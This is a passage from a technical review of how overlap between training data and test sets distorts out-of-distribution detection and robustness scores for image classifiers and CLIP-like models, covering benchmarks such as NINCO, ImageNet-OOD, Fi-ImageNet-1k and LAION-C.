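| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across all eleven sets in the comparison, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned figures are rough because most of the samples contain only 150 to 310 images and the best detector differs from set to set.

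EVA-02's error of 25.3% on the full Places set is less than half of the 56.5% that a perfect detector would score, but this doesn't show that it is a good detector. If the audited sample is typical, EVA-02 accepted at most about 43% of the images that showed a known class. Some of the known objects may be too small or unusual to recognize. Another possible reason is that EVA-02's pretraining included ImageNet-21K, which treats many of the overlapping categories as separate classes. Choosing the detector with the lowest error on the full set therefore partly rewards rejecting known objects. On Places, the best detector was NNGuide before cleaning and a version of the Mahalanobis detector afterwards.

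### Two test sets built to avoid the overlap

NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", contains 5,879 images in 64 categories, more than half of them from Species. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. As a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, they displayed a network's top five predictions beside each image. They removed any image with a visible known object, any doubtful case, and any image that did not show the unknown object, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

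They also interpreted the class names broadly. ImageNet's "orangutan" class includes the scientific name of only the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans too because the everyday word covers both. They did accept northern elephant seals as unknown, since these have no external ears and so are not sea lions.

Sorting the images into categories shows where a detector fails. A pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector accepted 27.5% of the images as known, on average over the 64 categories. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants, but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often classify as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they classify as bagels.

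NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple artificial images that any good detector should reject, such as noise, stripes and plain colours. Many detectors that do well on photographs fail on some of these sets. A pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black image, the kind a camera might produce if its lens were covered.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) raise a different objection, which also applies to NINCO. NINCO's images mostly come from sources other than ImageNet, so they may differ from the known images in style as well as content, and a detector could exploit that. To show how sensitive detectors are to appearance, Yang et al. enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence. But ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, ranked the original as more familiar than 99%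 of their unknown images and the enlarged version as more familiar than only 62%.

Yang and colleagues therefore took their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, which its creators collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, and tried to remove the overlap between the two datasets.

1. They dropped the 1,000 known classes and every category above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, a known class.
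2. They dropped all living things, because WordNet sorts them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree.
3. They dropped categories too closely related to the known classes. If a classifier knows only dogs and vehicles, for instance, it may in effect have learned "animal", and then a cat is not clearly unknown.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing categories that a person can tell apart from the known classes, which ruled out violas (too like violins) and aqualungs (which scuba divers wear).
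5. They spent another six hours removing images that might have the wrong label.

The resulting set has 31,807 images in 637 categories. Six hours gives one reviewer less than a second per image, so accidental overlap is more likely to have survived here than in NINCO. The set also leaves out living things, so it cannot test cases such as a fox that looks like a dog, whereas NINCO can because it includes many animals.

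On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beat the maximum probability by as much as one point of AUROC. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, ASH scored 79.5%, slightly below the 79.8% of the maximum probability. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, ASH scored 90.1% and the maximum probability 84.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new categories. The comparison alone does not prove this, because the two sets also show different objects, but the ostrich example also supports it.

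### Unknown objects among ImageNet's own images

The opposite mistake also occurs, in that some images used as known examples show no known class. In 2026, the ReImageNet project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these images and made a test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from those they confirmed belong to none of the classes.

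Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and examples of the known classes that the image most resembled or that people often confuse with its label. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as unknown only if all three agreed. The annotators confirmed 655 images as unknown, found a known class in 962, and set aside 980 as ambiguous. ImageNet labels one of the 655 "electric ray", but the image shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

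It is hard to judge whether an ambiguous image contains a known object. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet class, but the closer examination found a known object in 197 of them.

Errors on the known side distort ordinary detection scores much less than errors on the unknown side. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. If a detector ranked all of them as the most unusual, a cut-off that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images would accept 47,500 of the other 49,345, or 96.3%. The test would be only slightly easier or harder than intended. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, but an image labelled with the wrong known class still belongs on the known side.

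As a test set, however, the 655 images are very hard. The lowest error any detector achieved with a trained ImageNet classifier was 64.4%, using a classifier built on the pretrained network DINOv3. EVA-02 accepted 65.0% of the images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. With so few images, chance can shift these figures by up to about four points, which is enough to explain the difference between the two networks but not the gap between this test set and the others.

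The paper's abstract gives a lower minimum, 51%, because it also covers models like CLIP, which match images with text and need no training on ImageNet. These models compare an image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and a list of other names, then compute the share of the similarity that falls on the known classes.

score = Σ exp(s / 0.01) over known names / Σ exp(s / 0.01) over all names

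Here s is the similarity between the image and a name. Suppose the barb image has a similarity of 0.20 to "electric ray" and 0.22 to "Denison barb", and its similarities to the other names are negligible. The score is about 12%, and the detector flags the image. If "Denison barb" is not on the list and the closest other name has a similarity of 0.10, the score is almost 100%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 20 names of close relatives for each known class. With these names, the best model, SigLIP2, had an error of 51.3%, and adding general dictionary words lowered it to 51.2%. Without any extra names, its lowest error was 71.8%. The 64.4% is therefore the best result for trained classifiers, and 51% is the best for any system in the study.

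### Detection or fine-grained naming

SigLIP2's error fell to 6.0% when the researchers gave it the correct names for the 655 images. Although this is not a usable detector, since nobody has a list of the unknown objects in advance, it means that the model's features already separate most of these images from the known classes and that the model lacks the right alternative label. To that extent, Fi-ImageNet-1k tests whether a system has a label for objects such as Denison barbs. The same is true of parts of NINCO, where a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals.

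Fine distinctions do not fully explain why models accept these images as known. The annotators classed 358 of the images as close relatives of their original label, such as another breed or a near-identical instrument, and 297 as ordinary. Eight image-text models, using only the known class names and the maximum probability, accepted on average 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the ordinary images. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report this split for trained classifiers.

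Even the ordinary images may be hard because each had already passed a human check as an example of a known class, so the set consists of pictures that misled people. ImageNet's training images went through the same kind of check, and some are probably mislabeled in the same way, which would teach a classifier to accept such pictures. An error of 64.4% on this set is a poor guide to how often a detector would accept unknown objects in ordinary use.

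Recognizing close relatives and rejecting distant objects also seem to be partly separate abilities. Averaged over the eight models, a list of dictionary words far from the known classes gave an error of 1.2% on iNaturalist plants and 74.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, while the GPT-written relatives gave 40.4% and 58.6%. A detector tuned to one kind of unknown object can therefore perform poorly on the other.

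In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a larger test. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 unknown, putting similar classes on opposite sides. Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. Using one collection for both halves avoids differences in style, but ImageNet's labels sometimes confuse similar classes, so some images are on the wrong side of the split. NegLabel, the method that uses dictionary words, had the highest AUROC of nine methods on the usual test sets (94.8%), where the unknown classes are less similar to the known ones, but came eighth on this one (72.2%).

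Whether fine-grained naming should count as detection depends on the task. A car's camera can treat an unfamiliar breed as a dog without harm, but a wildlife survey may need to detect a new species that resembles a familiar one. Noda and colleagues also tested photographs from wildlife cameras, with half of the categories treated as unknown. Training CLIP on 16 examples per known class with a method called LoCoOp raised its accuracy on known classes from 7.6% to 45.4%, but its AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell from 72.5% to 65.5% with the same scoring rule.

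## Test categories that the model has already seen in training

Even after objects from the classifier's own classes are removed, a test set may contain categories that the network saw in training. A classifier of dogs, cats and horses has no fox class, for example, but the network may have seen foxes as outlier images or during pretraining. Such exposure tends to make a detector look better prepared for unforeseen objects than it is, while leaving the classifier's own classes in the test set tends to make it look worse than it is.

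### Same image, same category, similar category

If the same photograph of a fox is in both the outlier set and the test set, the network may have memorized it, so a good score is no evidence that the network would reject photographs of other foxes.

If the outlier set contains photographs of foxes other than those in the test set, a good score shows that the network can recognize a fox in a new picture. This is ordinary classification with "fox" as an extra category, and it reveals little about how the network handles objects missing from the outlier set.

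If the training outliers include wolves and jackals but no foxes, a network tested on foxes has to generalize to a new category. The result supports a claim about animals related to the outliers, but not about unrelated categories such as teapots.

Software can find duplicate images, but removing shared categories takes human judgement. A key principle in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is that training outliers and unknown test images must not share categories, although their categories can be similar.

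### What Outlier Exposure removed and what it kept

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues described their outlier sets as entirely disjoint from the test data. To achieve this, they removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, but they did not remove whole categories of object.

Other pictures of the same objects could remain in the outlier training data. For example, one test of the CIFAR-10 classifier used CIFAR-100 images as unknown objects. Tiny Images, the source of both sets, held about 1,500 pictures per noun, so the 1% sample used in many of the experiments would contain about 15 per noun. ImageNet has a similar problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the larger ImageNet collection has a "king vulture" category, while ImageNet-1K has "vulture". A classifier tested on vultures as unknown objects could therefore have trained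 on king vultures as outliers.

Related categories cannot explain all of the improvement, however. The Tiny ImageNet classifier became much better at detecting other ImageNet categories, which are related to its outliers, but it also got better at detecting house numbers. When the cut-off was set to catch 95% of the house-number images, the share of known images wrongly flagged fell from 52% to 0.4%.

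Overlap does not guarantee an improvement either. Tiny Images almost certainly contained more cats and trucks, yet training on it hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images. A few pictures of each object among hundreds of thousands of outliers may have had little effect.

The scene classifier's results are harder to interpret. The share of known images it wrongly flagged fell from 86% to 65% when the unknown images were ImageNet objects, but did not improve when they were unfamiliar scenes. Overlap could explain the difference, since the training outliers came from ImageNet's parent collection. But unfamiliar scenes are also harder to detect whatever the outliers are, because they look more like the known scenes than objects do.

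### A large gain from pretraining

Pretraining can expose a network to far more categories than an outlier set does. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown set. The best AUROC was about 96%, up from the previous record of 85%. But ImageNet-21K covers many of the supposedly unknown categories, including kinds of cat, dog, ship and truck.

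The table gives results for several of their networks. BiT is a family of ResNets.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
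| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| BiT, smaller | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |

Exposure to the categories is not enough by itself, because the smaller BiT also trained on ImageNet-21K with labels and did worse than the earlier record. Labels do seem to help, since of the two transformers with about 89% accuracy, the one pretrained with labels had an AUROC about four points higher. Labelled pretraining teaches a network to separate categories such as cars and pickup trucks, which this test requires. The transformer pretrained without labels still beat the old record, but it too may have seen pictures of the test categories, so its improvement could come from that exposure or from better features in general.

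Fort and colleagues instead attribute the gain to large-scale pretraining, which they say makes networks less dependent on superficial cues. They also tested deliberate exposure by training a simple classifier on the network's features, with the unknown categories as extra classes, and using the total probability of the known classes as the score. One picture of each CIFAR-10 category, ten in all, raised the AUROC from about 96% to 98.7%. Ten pictures per category raised it to 99.5%. A very small overlap can therefore change the AUROC noticeably if the training uses it directly.

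The researchers estimated human performance by taking the test themselves, and scored an AUROC of 96%. They looked for pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 categories because ten are easier to remember than a hundred. Like the model, they already knew the categories that the test treats as unknown.

### Seen and unseen categories in NINCO

Some test sets, such as ImageNet-O and both SSB sets, are drawn from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on the full collection may have trained on the exact test photographs with their correct labels.

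NINCO allows a better check because nearly all its images come from other sources. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K considerably improved detection on NINCO, especially for detectors that use the network's features. A pretrained BiT with an accuracy of only 82% beat every network trained on ImageNet-1K alone, including several more accurate ones.

To test whether exposure explained this, Bitterwolf and colleagues split the test categories into 55 that belong to an ImageNet-21K class and nine that do not. If pretraining helped only by showing the network the test categories, it should make little difference on those nine. The table averages their results over the six network designs tested both with and without pretraining. It gives the share of unknown images accepted at the cut-off that accepts 95% of known ones.

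| Detector and test categories | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, 55 seen | 67.1% | 52.9% | 14.2 points |
| Maximum probability, 9 unseen | 72.2% | 64.7% | 7.5 points |
| Mahalanobis distance, 55 seen | 65.2% | 54.8% | 10.4 points |
| Mahalanobis distance, 9 unseen | 58.1% | 40.4% | 17.7 points |

Pretraining helped about twice as much on the seen categories with the maximum probability, but it helped more on the unseen ones with the Mahalanobis distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found no substantial difference in the effect of pretraining between the two groups. They urge caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty, and nine categories are very few. ImageNet-21K may also contain categories closely related to the unseen ones. Still, the results suggest that pretraining also helps with categories the network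 has not seen.

A network can also fail to flag a category as unknown even though it saw that category in pretraining. The pretrained transformer, for example, accepted nearly all of NINCO's fur seals as known. Fine-tuning on a set of classes that includes sea lions but not fur seals may have weakened the network's ability to distinguish the two, or the detector may not have used that ability.

*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) treats unknown inputs that resemble the pretraining data as a separate problem and calls them "PT-OOD." This problem matters more now that developers often adjust a pretrained network only lightly and keep most of what it learned.

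### Detectors built on CLIP

CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions, so it has probably seen most everyday objects. In their survey, Li and colleagues warn that this overlap between training and test categories can inflate detection scores. A detector that uses phrases such as "not a dog" may recognize a test category from pretraining instead of inferring that the object is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which CLIP uses what it has learned to assign an unknown object to a known class.

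The usual tests do little to rule out that the model has already seen the test categories in training. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) still relies mainly on images of species, scenes and textures, and adds ImageNet-22K and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

Some detectors are given the names of the unknown categories. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the ten CIFAR-10 categories along with those of the hundred known ones, and it reached an AUROC of 94.8% without training on either set. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, point out that knowing all the unknown classes in advance can be considered an unfair advantage.

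Other methods in the survey use guessed names. EOE, for example, prompts a language model for categories that look like each known class, such as animals that resemble a horse. Some guesses may match the test categories, but a developer could make the same guesses before deployment, so this is a fair use of prior knowledge. AdaNeg, also in the survey, stores actual unknown images in a memory bank. Its score therefore measures how well it adapts to the unknown objects it encounters, rather than how well it rejects them the first time they appear.

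Broad exposure in training has not made CLIP a reliable detector on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two CLIP models without further training and found them uncompetitive with ImageNet-1K classifiers. The better one accepted about 67% of the unknown images. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested 84 such models on NINCO and other sets and called them competitive. The choice of detection method may explain part of the disagreement. In the NINCO results, a ResNet-50 accepted 72% of the unknown images when using the maximum probability, more than the better CLIP model, but 62% with its best method. Tu and colleagues also found that detection depended on the source of CLIP's training data, so a result for one CLIP model may not hold for another.

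### Whether prior exposure should count

A developer who needs a system to reject foxes has no reason to mind that the network learned about foxes during pretraining. Most objects in front of a camera are ordinary, and a large image collection is likely to include them. People also rely on what they know, since someone who has seen foxes can tell more easily that one is not a dog. Fort and colleagues add that using known outliers is practical, because teams that need very reliable detection are willing to collect some, and a continuously retrained system can learn from each one it catches. A test that withholds this knowledge from the detector would underestimate the deployed system's performance.

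The objection to testing on seen categories is that detection is supposed to protect against objects that nobody foresaw. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unknown objects from categories it has seen and 60% of the rest. A test with only seen categories gives 95%, but if half of the unknown objects in use are from unseen categories, the detector catches only 77.5%. A newly launched product or an undescribed species cannot be in the training data, and a warning may matter most for such objects. Overlap also makes it harder to compare methods, because one may score higher due to a larger pretraining set rather than a better way of scoring images.

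An AUROC of 96% is a reasonable estimate of how well the system of Fort and colleagues separates cats and trucks from the CIFAR-100 classes, but it is weak evidence of how well the system detects objects absent from ImageNet-21K. The nine unseen NINCO categories are more relevant to such objects. Pretraining helped with these categories, but the best detector still accepted more than a quarter of their images.

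### Keeping training and test categories apart

Researchers can separate training outliers from test outliers by whole groups of data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) did this with 158 datasets of signals such as heartbeats and movements. The training outliers came from other signal types when the unknown test signals were of the same type as the known ones, and from the same type when the unknown test signals were of other types.

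Under this rule, outliers helped only a little. On the archive of multichannel signals, they lowered the share of similar unknown signals accepted from 6.1% to 4.9%, but raised the share of dissimilar ones from 3.3% to 4.2%. Mixing known signals with the outliers lowered the share of dissimilar ones to 3.0%. Standard Outlier Exposure accepted 76% of the similar unknown signals, compared with 63% when using an ordinary network's confidence. The gains may be small partly because the new method already worked well without outliers, and signals may behave differently from images. Even so, the experiment shows that outliers can help less, or not at all, when they are unlike the test data.

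The simplest way to keep pretraining from contaminating the tests is to use networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues did so for this reason with all 56 networks they compared. This makes the comparison between training methods fairer, but excludes the pretrained networks that many developers now use. Test categories can still appear in training, because an ImageNet-1K photograph can show an unlabelled object in the background.

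New photographs keep training images out of the test, but a new picture of a fur seal still shows a familiar animal. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing on specialized subjects, such as tissue samples and satellite images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested models on satellite images and textures, holding out some categories of each as unknown. CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting the held-out textures, and a small ResNet-18 trained on the known textures did much better.

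This does not prove that leakage inflated CLIP's scores elsewhere. CLIP is also bad at naming the known textures, so it may have failed because textures in general were unfamiliar to it. A cleaner test would combine known classes that CLIP recognizes well with unknown objects it has never seen.

The most direct check is to remove the overlapping category and retrain. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) did this for scanned documents. The test treated memos as unknown, although the network had trained on them as a known class. The AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing, because the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. It rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. The overlap lowered the score here, but it would probably have raised the score if the network had trained on memos as outliers.

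Balachandran also devised a check that needs no retraining. It flags a class that a classifier with access to the labels can separate almost perfectly but that detectors fitted only to known data miss. In experiments on CIFAR images, it found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard test pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the task. The check is designed to find supposedly unknown classes in the known training data, so it does not address overlap with pretraining data.

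To measure that effect, researchers would have to remove the CIFAR-10 categories and their close relatives from ImageNet-21K, pretrain the transformer again and repeat the CIFAR-100 test. None of these studies includes that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 85% to 96% came from pretraining on the test categories.

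## Test image styles that web-scale training sets already contain

Training and test images can also overlap in style. A sketch of a dog is a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of dogs but hardly any sketches. A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes plenty of animal sketches, so if a network trained on it recognizes the dog, that is weak evidence that the network would work well on a style missing from its training set.

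OpenAI did not publish the 400 million captioned web images it used to train CLIP, its 2021 image-text model. Researchers therefore often train their own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public web collection of about the same size.

CLIP classifies images in unusual styles far more accurately than networks trained on ImageNet do. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared two ResNet-50-type networks. The one trained on ImageNet correctly classified 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet images, 35.1% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 22.2% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories. The CLIP version was less accurate on the ordinary images, at 59.9%, but more accurate on the renditions, at 60.5%, and the sketches, at 35.5%.

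### What a search for duplicates can find

CLIP's developers checked whether test images might also be in their training data by running a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets. They then compared CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no match. The median share of matched images was 2.2%, and accuracy differed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. Including the matched images raised accuracy most on a set of bird photographs, where 12.1% of the images had a match and the gain was 0.6 points. In a test that asked for the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had a match, but including them added just 0.2 points, perhaps because the training captions often did not mention the place.

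The developers noted that their detector could have missed copies and that matched images may be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many matches were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the matched images was about 20% lower.

A search for duplicates also cannot detect a shared style. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 test sketches have copies in the training data, and that a copy raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%. The copies then raise overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. If the training data also contain millions of other sketches, these may improve accuracy on all 1,000 test images. Sketches with and without copies would benefit equally, so comparing the two groups would not measure this effect.

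In a similar check in 2024, Wang and colleagues compared test images with YFCC100M, a photo collection that supplied a small part of CLIP's training data, and removed the matches from the tests. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs repainted in artistic styles. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. The evidence is thin, because the removed images may have been easier than the rest in ImageNetV2 and harder than the rest in Stylized ImageNet. Like the 2021 check, this one did not retrain CLIP, so it cannot show what CLIP would have learned without the overlapping images.

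### Retraining without the closest images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) changed the training data instead. They had found that CLIP was more accurate on sketches that closely resembled an image in LAION. Accuracy was 35% for sketches with no close counterpart and up to 69% for those with a duplicate. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

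The researchers removed repeated images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP features. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.

delete x if s(t, x) > max over ImageNet images z of s(t, z)

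The researchers pruned LAION separately for each of six test sets and trained a new CLIP model from scratch each time. For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a sketched dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. The remaining web images were then no closer to the test set than ImageNet's were. The test sets included ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles.

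| Test set | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Accuracy fell noticeably only on renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches, the two tests with the most close matches in LAION. Even there, CLIP kept most of its advantage. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's lead over that figure, called its effective robustness, shrank only from about 36 points to 31. Pruning for all six tests at once gave similar results, with accuracies of 67.9% on ImageNet-R and 44.1% on the sketches.

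Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches do not explain most of CLIP's performance and that the scale and diversity of its data must help it learn more general features. But they did not claim to have measured its accuracy on a truly new style. For a test sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects.

### Retraining without a whole style

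A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the style itself from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (fine, realistic texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the deduplicated LAION collection, with the acceptance threshold set so that 98% of accepted decisions were correct on held-out images. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, since 22 of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked were natural photographs and another 119 were ambiguous.

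They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, of which five contain photographs and seven contain renditions.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

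CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. Its effective robustness on sketches and renditions fell close to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

The natural set also lacks the ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of the collection, but their absence probably didn't cause the drop. The training set in the second row has no ambiguous images either, apart from sorting errors, and training on it gave slightly better results on renditions than training on random LAION images.

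The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions, such as drawings, a network needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding renditions was much more efficient than adding photographs, and training sets with about equal numbers of each were among the best overall.

The two retraining experiments seem to disagree because they removed different images. When the researchers ran their new classifiers on the pruned collection from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, was still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. The 2023 model was therefore trained without the sketches most like the test images but with millions of other renditions, whereas the 2024 model was trained only on photographs. The 2023 model could learn from photographs what a dog looks like, and from sketches of cats and horses how a drawing simplifies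 an animal.

Close matches to individual test images thus account for a small part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, while the presence of the style in the training data accounts for more than half. The 2023 finding about close matches still holds, but it is no longer good evidence that CLIP performs well on styles missing from its training data.

The 2024 experiments used one network design and at most 57 million images, far fewer than the 400 million behind OpenAI's CLIP. The loss was similar at every size from 4 million to 57 million, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that it would disappear at larger scales. They did not check whether the natural and rendition sets show the same kinds of object, so some of the effect could come from missing objects. They also tested only one broad change of style. Tu and colleagues give some evidence that the choice of training set also matters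 for other kinds of change. CLIP models trained on LAION did better on unusually shaped objects, and those trained on OpenAI's collection did better on unusual backgrounds and poses. This pattern held for LAION subsets from 80 million to 2 billion images.

### Tests made to be unfamiliar

Researchers still test web-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) included both in what it calls the "out-of-distribution benchmark" for models like CLIP.

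In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is also out of date because noise, blur and compression are common on the web. They easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. Wang and colleagues had suspected the opposite, since CLIP was less accurate on ImageNet-C than networks trained on ImageNet. But CLIP was also less accurate on clean images, which may explain most of that gap.

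LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image in short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
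- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The network only has to choose between 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. A standard measure of the distance between image collections was about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, compared with about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION. Networks also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence by itself, since covering most of an object makes it hard to recognize however familiar the covering is. The glitch effect is based on a public program, so it probably occurs on the web, but rarely.

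The table gives a selection of the results. All the networks except GPT-4o and Gemini received their final training on ImageNet-1K.

| Model or person | Main source of training images | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 19.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50 with RandAugment | ImageNet-1K | 24.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 with RandAugment | ImageNet-1K | 33.2% |
| Base vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21K | 47.1% |
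| Base vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 2 billion LAION images | 36.4% |
| Huge vision transformer | 2 billion LAION images | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | 50.2% |
| Average of 19 people | – | 47.0% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% |

EVA, a giant vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the highest score, 67.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do.

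The best networks beat the best person by a wide margin on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly matched people on the other three distortions. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think networks then rely on the background that is still visible. The background can help a network name a dog without recognizing the dog under the stickers.

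Exposure to the distortions raises accuracy on LAION-C too. When the researchers fine-tuned the huge transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This shows that most of the distorted images contain enough information to classify them. The result also means that LAION-C will stop being a test of unfamiliar distortions if developers train on it, or if its images spread across the web and into later training sets.

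ImageNet-C is still useful. Among 40 networks that did reasonably well on it, its rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66 (Kendall's tau), so the two tests rank a pair of networks in the same order about 83% of the time. Familiar corruptions can still cause errors. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of models that answer questions about images. Mild glass blur, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, lowered accuracy on one set of questions by about 8 points on average, and resampling or bending the image lowered it by up to 34 points.

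A test can also use real images that are rare on the web. *ICONIC-444* (2026) consists of industrial images, which CLIP classified poorly. *OODBench* (2026) instead tries to estimate the overlap between test images and training data. For photographs selected because they show unusual objects or combinations, it estimates that the overlap in content is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. Outsiders cannot make this estimate for models whose training data are secret.

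### Comparing augmentation with more data

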